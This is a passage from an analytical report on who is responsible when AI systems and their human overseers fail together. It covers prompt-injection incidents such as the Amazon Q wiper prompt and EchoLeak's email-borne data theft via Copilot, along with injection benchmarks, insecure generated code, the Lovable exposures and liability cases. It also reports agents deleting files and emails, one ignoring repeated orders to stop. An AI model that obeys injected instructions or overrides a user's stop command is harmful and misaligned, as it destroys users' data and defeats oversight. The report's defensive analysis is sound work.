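| The model separates instructions from data | The ability to give the model orders | False statements in the material can still mislead the model and the user |
| The model has no private information or powerful tools | The chance to steal data or cause direct damage | Hidden instructions can still distort the answer, as when a CV gets its author ranked first |
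| The user treats the material as suspect | Attacks that need the user to open or approve something | Attacks through material that the agent collects by itself |

The first condition is the hardest to remove. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Adir Gruss of the security company Aim Security, who says agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He calls this their basic design flaw and compares them to a person who follows every instruction he reads.

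Some flaws depend on the user. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes one in the software behind Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's settings could run automatically. The commands did not have to pass through the model, so this was not strictly a prompt injection. A user who declined was safe, but developers often open other people's projects to find out what is in them, and they are asked whether to trust a project before they have looked.

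In other cases the user's caution is only part of the defence. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) covers prompt injections that worked only if a user had a chat open and the malicious file was deliberately accessed. The assistant could run some of the commands involved without human confirmation.

### The tampered Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, someone outside Amazon added instructions to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code that directed its assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The person who claimed responsibility said they had submitted a change to the extension's public code on 13 July. The tampered version came out on 17 July. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though that is not the number who received the tampered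 version.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with overly broad permissions. An outsider obtained the token and used it to add code to the project, and the next release automatically included that code. The underlying risk, according to a companion AWS bulletin (2025), is that a build system that automatically runs code from unknown contributors gives that code access to everything the system can reach, including its credentials.

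Code review should have caught the change before release, but AWS does not say whether anyone reviewed it. Users had little chance of catching it themselves. They trusted an official update from a large supplier, which is normally sensible, and those who followed the standard advice to keep software current installed it.

A model that separated instructions from data perfectly might not have helped either. The text came with the product, so the model would probably have received it as a legitimate instruction. As a separate safeguard, a model could still have refused an order to destroy everything.

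AWS found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running. The person responsible told reporters that the code was deliberately defective, as a warning about Amazon's security. Both accounts could be true, and in both, the defect prevented damage rather than any of Amazon's own checks. In its first statement, quoted by SC Media, AWS said only that someone had "attempted" a modification. Two days later, it confirmed in an updated bulletin that customers had received the code. After researchers demonstrated a related weakness, AWS (2026) audited its other public projects and reported that nobody else had exploited it.

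### EchoLeak, which needed no click

In January 2025, Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. An attacker only had to send the user an email, and the user did not have to click on anything. Copilot scanned the user's mail in the background, and instructions in the email could make it retrieve confidential material and expose it to the attacker. Copilot then hid where the instructions had come from.

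Here Copilot treated a stranger's email like the user's own requests, with no barrier between outside mail and internal files. The protections meant to keep each user's files private failed, presumably because Copilot was reading the files with the user's own access. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block this kind of attack at several points.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. It tried a fix in April and found more problems in May. Gruss considers this very slow and attributes it partly to the problem being new. His company sells protection against such attacks, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft also rated the flaw critical. Microsoft says no customers were affected, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation.

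Users could not have protected themselves in this case by distrusting every email, never clicking a link and reading every approval request, which shows the limit of blaming them. As with Apple's darts notification, this counts as a combined failure only if an investigator applies the test to the people who let Copilot read both strangers' mail and confidential files. Even they were not obviously careless, because an office assistant that cannot read both is much less useful. Customers who switched Copilot on also relied on Microsoft's protections, which they could not easily test, given that Aim's researchers spent about three months examining the product.

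### Resistance to prompt injection in late 2026

The best current products resist most known attacks, but they differ widely. Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using versions available on 17 July 2026. In real use, a successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

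| Models and settings | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models without extra safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for this test, which compared its own product with a competitor's. The testers left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions, so the figures may understate how well a complete product resists attack. The figures may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have released newer models since.

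They may also overstate it. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, not against any of the products tested, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the chosen target. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode's check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic points out that the attacks were designed to find the check's weaknesses, so the miss rate for ordinary traffic should be lower. For someone facing a determined attacker, though, the rate on designed attacks is more relevant.

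The zero in the table is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if all 720 attempts against a model were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike, so the real sample is the 72 scenarios, and the limit rises to about 4%.

Even low success rates matter because attacks are easy to repeat. At a rate of 0.09%, a malicious message that reached 100,000 agents would succeed against about 90 of them. The average also does not show which attacks worked. If it covers the same three models, 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Anthropic does not say whether both came from one scenario. If they did, and against the same model, that attack succeeded in two of ten runs, or 20%, and an attacker would use it instead of the other 71.

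Wang and colleagues note that safety benchmarks for agents keep the user's role fixed. This test does the same, so it cannot show whether a user would have seen the attack, stopped it or been able to undo it.

### Confidence in insecure generated code

If a user has published a program with a security flaw, an attacker can exploit the flaw without injecting anything. Insecure code usually works, so someone who tests only whether the program works will not find the flaw.

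*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known experiment on this, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It analysed five programming tasks by 47 people, mostly students, of whom 33 had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. The assisted group wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks. On one task, 36% of them, compared with 7% of the others, left a database open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes the command the database receives. Yet on every task the assisted group was more confident, on average, that its code was secure. The evidence for an overall effect on security was weaker than the paper's reputation suggests, because the difference with all tasks pooled just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

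Later experiments with better models have not clearly reproduced either effect. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) gave 159 developers a web programming task with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, but the study was only large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Experience may help less with newer tools, since it did not reliably predict how well engineers handled security in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an observational study of 15 engineers.

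In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. The developers knew that the researchers would judge security. None of their solutions was fully secure. Developers acknowledged this for 8 of the 44 solutions written without Copilot and 3 of the 44 written with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overconfidence about security therefore seems to be common among programmers whether or not they use AI.

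On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Code that doesn't run can't leak data, so an assistant that helps more people finish can put more insecure software into use, even if it makes no individual program less secure.

Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. When the researchers later added a request for a security review to the saved chats, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of insecure encryption settings. It did not help with several other flaws, so requesting a review is useful but not enough.

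Newer models still write insecure code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% on its security tasks across more than 100 models, and 68% for GPT-5.5, the best of the 11 models in its summer 2026 tests. The average was 55% when the company began testing, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026). Veracode sells security testing, and most of the models in its average are ones a careful buyer would no longer choose, but 68% is still a low score for the best of a recent group.

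Coding agents also copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five agents identical tasks in two versions of real software projects, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average in the insecure version, and fell from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern. The researchers had picked 20 tasks where closely related code existed, so the effect is probably smaller in most work. In a second experiment, insecure neighbouring programs that were irrelevant to the task lowered the share by only 3.4 points.

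Telling an agent to follow the project's existing style, as many teams do, made it copy more flaws. Telling it to be careful reduced the copying in the real projects but did not stop it. When asked to review their own flawed code, agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, but a user who never asks for a review will not benefit from this ability. All the code under review was flawed, so the figure does not measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm. An attacker who planted insecure code in a project could exploit agents' tendency to copy flaws, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

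*SWE-chat* (2026) found a similar pattern in records of real use: vibe-coded changes introduced scanner-detectable security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone. People may choose vibe coding for different projects, or care less about security in them, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

### The Lovable flaw

Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people without technical training create websites and apps by describing them. In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, noticed that one such app exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Palmer told Lovable, which replied that there was no issue. The next day he and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps featured on Lovable's site. In 170 of them, about 10%, anyone could read information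 about users, including names, financial details and secret keys for paid services.

The apps worked, so their makers had no reason to suspect a problem. The fault was in the rules for who can read the app's database, which someone who logs in and sees the right page can't see. A professional might have known to test what a stranger could see, but Lovable's customers used it because they were not professionals. In a series of posts, the company had told them that what they built was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while also recommending a human security review for sensitive data.

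Lovable then added a security scan, but according to Palmer's report it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they were correct. A clean result from such a scan can make matters worse by giving users another reason to trust an exposed app. Palmer worked for a competitor, and featured apps are not a random sample, so the 10% figure may not hold for Lovable apps in general. The official record of the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and notes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

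Similar problems continued in 2026. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an educational app that exposed 18,697 user records because its access check admitted anonymous visitors and blocked logged-in users.

Sometimes the mistake is in a setting, and the code may be fine. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Replit and two other services. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data, and Axios confirmed several cases itself, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting. Replit's chief executive replied that public apps are supposed to be accessible and that one click makes them private. Another supplier, Base44, said that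 owners had deliberately published two of the apps. Most of the 380,000 may well be public on purpose, but one hospital's app showed summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, which the hospital is very unlikely to have intended.

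## Who is responsible when both fail

Suppliers often respond to a combined failure by pointing to the customer's part in it. Lovable noted that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data, and Amazon called the Kiro outage "user error". Even when such a reply is accurate, it does not clear the supplier of responsibility, because in a combined failure either side could have prevented the harm.

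Responsibility also depends on what each party could do. Wang and colleagues describe a user's position by what the person can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails. They argue that whoever configured the deployment is partly responsible if a failure comes from limits on these abilities rather than from the model's output. An investigator can assess the same four abilities for a developer or an organisation.

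### Three positions on fault

| Who is at fault | First premise | Second premise | Third premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | The user or reviewer could have prevented the harm | Preventing it was their job | Other people's errors do not excuse them |
| The developer | The developer could foresee the misuse | A change to the product would have prevented the harm or made it less likely | The developer had no good reason to omit the change |
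| The organisation | It decided the access, workload and staffing | Those decisions made the error likely or let it do damage | It could have known this and decided differently |

Blaming the human for an agent's mistake is often unjustified because the human could not see the mistake or stop it in time. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. They also describe a director at Meta who works on AI alignment and who watched an OpenClaw agent delete her emails while she repeatedly told it to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the program, and by then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails. She had a better chance to prevent the loss earlier, when she gave the agent access to her inbox. She made that decision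 as the operator, so blaming her for it is different from blaming her for poor supervision.

The argument is much stronger against a lawyer who files invented cases. The lawyer can know that models fabricate, can look up each case, and can remove any false ones before filing. But the third premise is weaker than people who rely on it tend to assume. One person's error does not excuse another's.

A model's developer can foresee many kinds of misuse without seeing individual mistakes happen, so it is not always the supplier best placed to prevent or repair the harm. Anthropic could predict that some operators would leave powerful keys where an agent might find them, but it could not see the particular key at PocketOS or restore the deleted data. Railway, the cloud host, could have required confirmation before deleting a live volume, and it held the disaster backups.

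An organisation usually has the most time to act. Uber had months to review its recordings of drivers or put a second employee back in each car. But latent conditions contribute to nearly all accidents, so after almost any accident someone can find an earlier decision to criticise. The third premise guards against this by making responsibility depend on what the organisation could have known. Companies that switched on Microsoft 365 Copilot before researchers discovered EchoLeak had little chance of knowing about the flaw.

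All three positions can be right about the same accident, and all three can concern the same person. When Alexey Grigorev lost his course platform, he was the user, the reviewer and the operator, and nobody else in his organisation had set the conditions.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human, even if that person had very little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

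One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the panel had no direct indicator of the valve's position. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

One objection to the idea of a moral crumple zone is that it can excuse real negligence. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe illustrates the problem. Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The outcome looks like a moral crumple zone, since Uber had removed several other protections. But an attentive driver could have stopped in time, so she had far more control over the crash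 than the Three Mile Island operators had over what their panel showed.

One way to separate the driver's fault from Uber's is to ask whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same. Many drivers would have watched the road that evening, so the driver was negligent. But over months of uneventful trips, some drivers were bound to stop watching, and Uber knew from its own checks that some had. Uber was therefore also at fault for relying on drivers' attention while seldom checking it. Elish's concept is most useful as a reason to compare each party's blame with its control, but it doesn't show that the nearest human is innocent.

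### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

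In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot simply part of the airline's website.

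Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that a customer had no reason to trust that page more than the chatbot. In terms of the four abilities, Moffatt could see both statements but could not know which was true. The airline knew its own policy and could have compared the chatbot's answers with it. It could also have undone the harm by paying the refund. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

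The decision is well known but narrow. It came from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today acknowledges. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and did not submit the contract terms it said protected it. Rivers therefore did not have to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have changed the outcome. His reasoning about reliance also concerns an ordinary customer, whereas a lawyer such as Steven Schwartz had a professional duty to check ChatGPT's output.

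### Tesla and the driver who dropped his phone

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a stop sign. The car hit a parked SUV and pushed it into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

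Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% in August 2025. The table draws on the facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued before the trial.

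| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Know | He had to watch the road, and the car would not stop at signs | Its system had recorded 23 "strikeouts", or temporary lockouts for inattention, during his three months of ownership |
| See | The junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away | The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but gave no alert |
| Stop | He could have braked | It could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads or made the lockouts longer |
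| Undo | Nothing | Nothing |

At 62 mph, a car takes about 11 seconds to cover 1,000 feet. McGee said nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. According to the order, he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid it in the last five seconds. Over the previous three months, however, Tesla had the better opportunity. McGee was receiving a strikeout about every four days and often cleared it by stopping and shifting into park, then back into drive. He had already received one on the final trip. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that an expert for the victims thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, and that Tesla dismissed this claim as speculation.

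McGee knew that the car was not self-driving, but he also thought that it would stop for a parked car. US regulators concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* goes further and attributes McGee's belief to Tesla's marketing. The pre-trial evidence for this was thin. McGee said he had probably watched videos about the car, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel, but there was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's most misleading commercial. One of the victims' experts acknowledged having no empirical data showing that the name confused users.

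#### The argument for blaming only the driver

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed with three other trade groups, makes the fullest case for Tesla. It calls McGee reckless and argues that a manufacturer need not make a product foolproof or warn people of obvious risks. The victims said the car should have had three more safeguards: a limit on where Autopilot worked, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these were not standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when the company made it. It adds that braking for such obstacles could cause false alarms, which could lead to rear-end collisions.

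The point about false alarms is serious, since Uber had delayed its own software's braking for the same reason. The point about 2019 standards is less convincing for the other two safeguards. The NTSB had already recommended that manufacturers monitor drivers better and restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors had sold a system with a driver-facing camera that worked only on mapped highways since 2017, so both safeguards were practical even if they were unusual in the industry.

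It is harder to show that these safeguards would have prevented this crash. The victims' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without driver assistance. Under the counterfactual test, Tesla's part in the crash depends on whether McGee would have reached for his phone if he had not expected the car to cope. The jury evidently thought Tesla's design had contributed, but nobody can observe what McGee would have done without that expectation.

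#### The damages and the appeal

The jury awarded about $129 million in compensatory damages for the victims' losses. Tesla's 33% share was $42.6 million, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee's share would be about $86 million, but he had settled Benavides's claim separately for an undisclosed sum. Victims may not recover the full share of their losses assigned to each party at fault, especially when that party is an individual.

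Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The court received several briefs supporting Tesla in July. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects to punishing Tesla when the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. The driver's larger share of the blame doesn't settle the matter, because a company can play the smaller part in an accident and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation's other claim, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, matters more.

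Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's share, the limit would be about $128 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total instead of $243 million. If it means the full $129 million, the limit would be about $387 million and would not reduce the $200 million punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Until the court rules, the verdict shows how one jury divided the blame but is weak evidence of what manufacturers will have to pay.

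### When the law requires a human overseer

Courts divide responsibility after harm occurs, but many laws try to prevent harm by requiring a person to oversee the system. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks this can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, which allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them. Research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the requirement therefore makes a flawed system look acceptable without making it safe. It also shifts responsibility from the agencies and suppliers that chose the system to the employee who oversees it, creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone before any harm occurs.

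Green proposes requiring an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all, then present evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight. Under this proposal, the public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence before the agency adopts the system.

The best reply is that oversight has purposes other than catching errors. A person who loses a benefit because of an algorithm needs someone with the authority to hear an objection and reverse the decision. An overseer can also shut down a system that is plainly malfunctioning, which takes less vigilance than finding one bad decision among thousands. How well people catch errors also seems to depend greatly on how the oversight is arranged, judging by the gap between Anthropic's testers and the people in Yan's experiment.

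This reply justifies keeping a person who can hear appeals or stop the system, but it does not justify a rule that treats an overseer's presence as proof of safety. The variation between experiments supports Green's demand for evidence, because an agency cannot know without a test whether its own arrangement resembles the better or the worse one.

#### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) is responsible for that design. These requirements closely match the four abilities of knowing, seeing, stopping and undoing. For some systems that identify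 people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 26 covers the "deployer", the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system, which is usually the operator. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. An employer that gave one untrained clerk thousands of automated rejections to approve would struggle to argue that it had met these duties.

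The Act answers part of Green's criticism by placing duties on the developer and the organisation as well as on the overseer. But it sets no minimum catch rate, and Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians who had taken a course on AI were still misled by faulty advice.

These duties were postponed in 2026 and do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most coding agents are in neither group, so Articles 14 and 26 would not normally cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

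### Two outages without a known link to AI

All these arguments assume that an AI system contributed to the harm. People may easily suspect this after a large software failure, but it is often hard to show. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda describes two outages from November 2026 that nobody has linked to AI. On 12 November, Microsoft's online office services failed worldwide for about a day. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped every departing flight in the country for more than four hours.

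Microsoft's early explanation is that a network upgrade introduced a fault that stayed dormant until a later change exposed it. Such a fault is called a latent condition. At the FAA, a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site when one router began flooding others with traffic. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network, so they did not provide independent protection. In both cases, a routine change got past weak safeguards.

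The FAA outage came three days after the agency expanded an AI system for planning air traffic to the whole country, but the timing alone is poor evidence that AI caused it. An investigator would need a record that an AI system wrote, approved or applied the change that led to the outage, and some reason to think that without AI the change would have been safer or someone would have caught it. Even then, AI might be only one of several causes, as it was in the Kiro outage.

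A company's denial that AI was involved in a failure needs evidence too. Microsoft has said that AI agents were not involved, but it is describing its own failure and has not yet published its full report. A company may prefer to blame an employee rather than its AI product, as Amazon did, or to blame an AI system rather than admit that it never tested its backup. Replacing the FAA's AI planning system would have left the agency with the same backup on the same network.

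## Measures that reduce the combined risk

It helps to sort safeguards by what they change, because replacing an AI system does not fix a fault that lies elsewhere. The expected harm per output is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *D*, where *p* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *D* is the average damage from an uncaught error. If an agent produces 10,000 outputs a year with an error rate of 2%, a catch rate of 80% and €500 of damage per uncaught error, the expected harm is €20,000 a year. Halving the error rate, the share of errors that reviewers miss, or the damage per uncaught error would reduce this to €10,000.

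Good backups reduce risk more dependably than lower error rates or human review, because they work even if no one was paying attention. A lower error rate tends to make reviewers less careful, and reviewers may catch fewer errors when they are busy.

### Fewer model errors

A better model lowers the error rate, but rewording a request is easier. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, adding a block of text about permitted actions almost eliminated overstepping. An operator can put this text in the agent's standing instructions so that users don't have to remember to include it.

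The wording of a request also affects what a model leaves out. The models in Shin's radiology cases rarely missed an emergency when he asked for all significant findings. But broad requests produce longer answers, which take longer to check. Instructions can also fail in situations their author did not foresee, as happened at PocketOS.

### Helping people catch errors

#### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

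A *cognitive forcing function* makes people stop and think about an answer before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. In one version for AI, users commit to their own answer before they see the system's.

Errors are easier to catch when a doctor answers before seeing the model's answer. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases and the doctor in 20%, independently. Then only the model is wrong in 8% of cases, only the doctor in 18%, and both in 2%. If the doctor answers first, the two answers differ in at least 26% of cases, and each disagreement is a reason to look again. A doctor who sees the model's answer first may never form a separate opinion, and so may miss the model's errors in the 8% of cases where the doctor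 alone would have been right.

The evidence that forcing functions reduce automation bias is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that they do so more reliably than explanations, at least in single, separate decisions. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatric care, where three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among participants with little inclination for effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues report that such people are also more likely to overrely on AI, so forcing functions may be least effective for the people who most need them. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse or caused alert fatigue among physicians.

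The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study all answered before seeing the AI's answer, yet some still switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show whether answering first helped.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier work in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance. The most effective measures were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. An employee with a daily quota will probably look for a way around such measures, so operators should reserve them for decisions that justify the delay.

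Explanations are less annoying, but across five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, they reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If a model flags two invoices as duplicates and shows their matching numbers, a clerk can confirm this in seconds. If it gives reasons why a borrower is likely to default, a loan officer may have to redo the assessment to know whether those reasons are sound.

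This condition may help explain why similar displays have had different results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which splitting a data analysis into editable subgoals and assumptions made users better at verifying it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that also showed assumptions, but it did not make people meaningfully more accurate. Showing an assumption probably helps little if the user has no quick way to test it.

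#### Displaying uncertainty

Reviewers can use uncertainty scores to find the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and 15 of those are among the 200 most uncertain drafts. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in what they read would catch 16 by reading every draft and 12 by reading only those 200. The shorter review would catch three quarters as many errors with a fifth of the reading, but it would miss all five errors in the other 800 drafts.

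Wording can convey uncertainty too. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study judged answers more accurately when the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence. However, Ibrahim and colleagues note that uncertainty is harder to compute reliably for language models than for older predictive systems. An uncertainty score also covers only what the model wrote, so it would not have helped with the emergencies left out in Shin's cases.

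#### Planting known errors

An operator can plant known errors in a reviewer's ordinary work. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. The share of planted errors that the reviewer stops estimates the catch rate, which cannot be determined from an approval rate. Planting also makes errors more common. If two of a reviewer's 100 weekly items contain real errors, adding five items with planted errors raises the share of items containing errors from 2% to 6.7%.

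The best evidence that this sustains attention comes from tests by Wolfe and colleagues, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. The participants were searching images, so the benefit is less certain for someone reading contracts or database changes.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, including those that are hard to spot, or the measured catch rate will be too high. The system must also stop a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. Telling reviewers about the programme is fairer to them, and expecting errors may make them more careful.

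#### Training

Training is popular because it requires no change to the product, but the evidence for general courses about AI is weak. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed such a course, and faulty advice still misled them, although the course may have helped somewhat. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of incidents with agents did not review agents' actions more closely.

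Knowledge of the subject seems more useful than instruction about automation bias. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers caught far more hidden defects than beginners did. An operator with a limited budget should probably fund practice at finding realistic errors, with feedback, before a lecture on automation bias. However, such practice takes longer and applies to a narrower range of work.

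#### Fewer, larger decisions

A programmer who spends 50 minutes a day reading 200 small requests could instead spend ten minutes on each of five important decisions, which is enough time to look at the data and check the backup.

There is little direct evidence for this trade. Yan's experiment showed no visible benefit from fewer requests, but it was too short to measure the effect on a tired reviewer.

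Someone also has to identify the important decisions in advance, but steps that look minor can have dangerous results, as the swap of two state files at DataTalks.Club did. Grigorev would have had a much better chance of stopping the final command if he had seen a list of what it would delete, including the course database.

### Limiting the damage

| Measure | How it limits damage | Cost or weak point |
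|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The server rejects actions outside the agent's rights | The agent sometimes cannot finish legitimate work, so users ask for wider rights |
| Separate test and live systems | Mistakes in the test copy do not reach customers | The copy needs upkeep, and a shared key can undo the separation |
| Delayed deletion | Deleted data stays recoverable for a set period | Storage costs more, and privacy law may require faster deletion |
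| Staged release | A change reaches a small group first | Release takes longer, and a small group may not reveal a rare fault |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | The operator can restore data after every other safeguard has failed | Work since the last copy is lost, and an untested backup may not work |

The evidence for these measures comes mainly from accidents and from how the software works, rather than from trials. The lack of trials matters less here than it would for staff training, because a server rejects a forbidden command however tired the reviewer is. Whether people will set the measures up correctly is less certain, given that access was too broad at PocketOS and Amazon.

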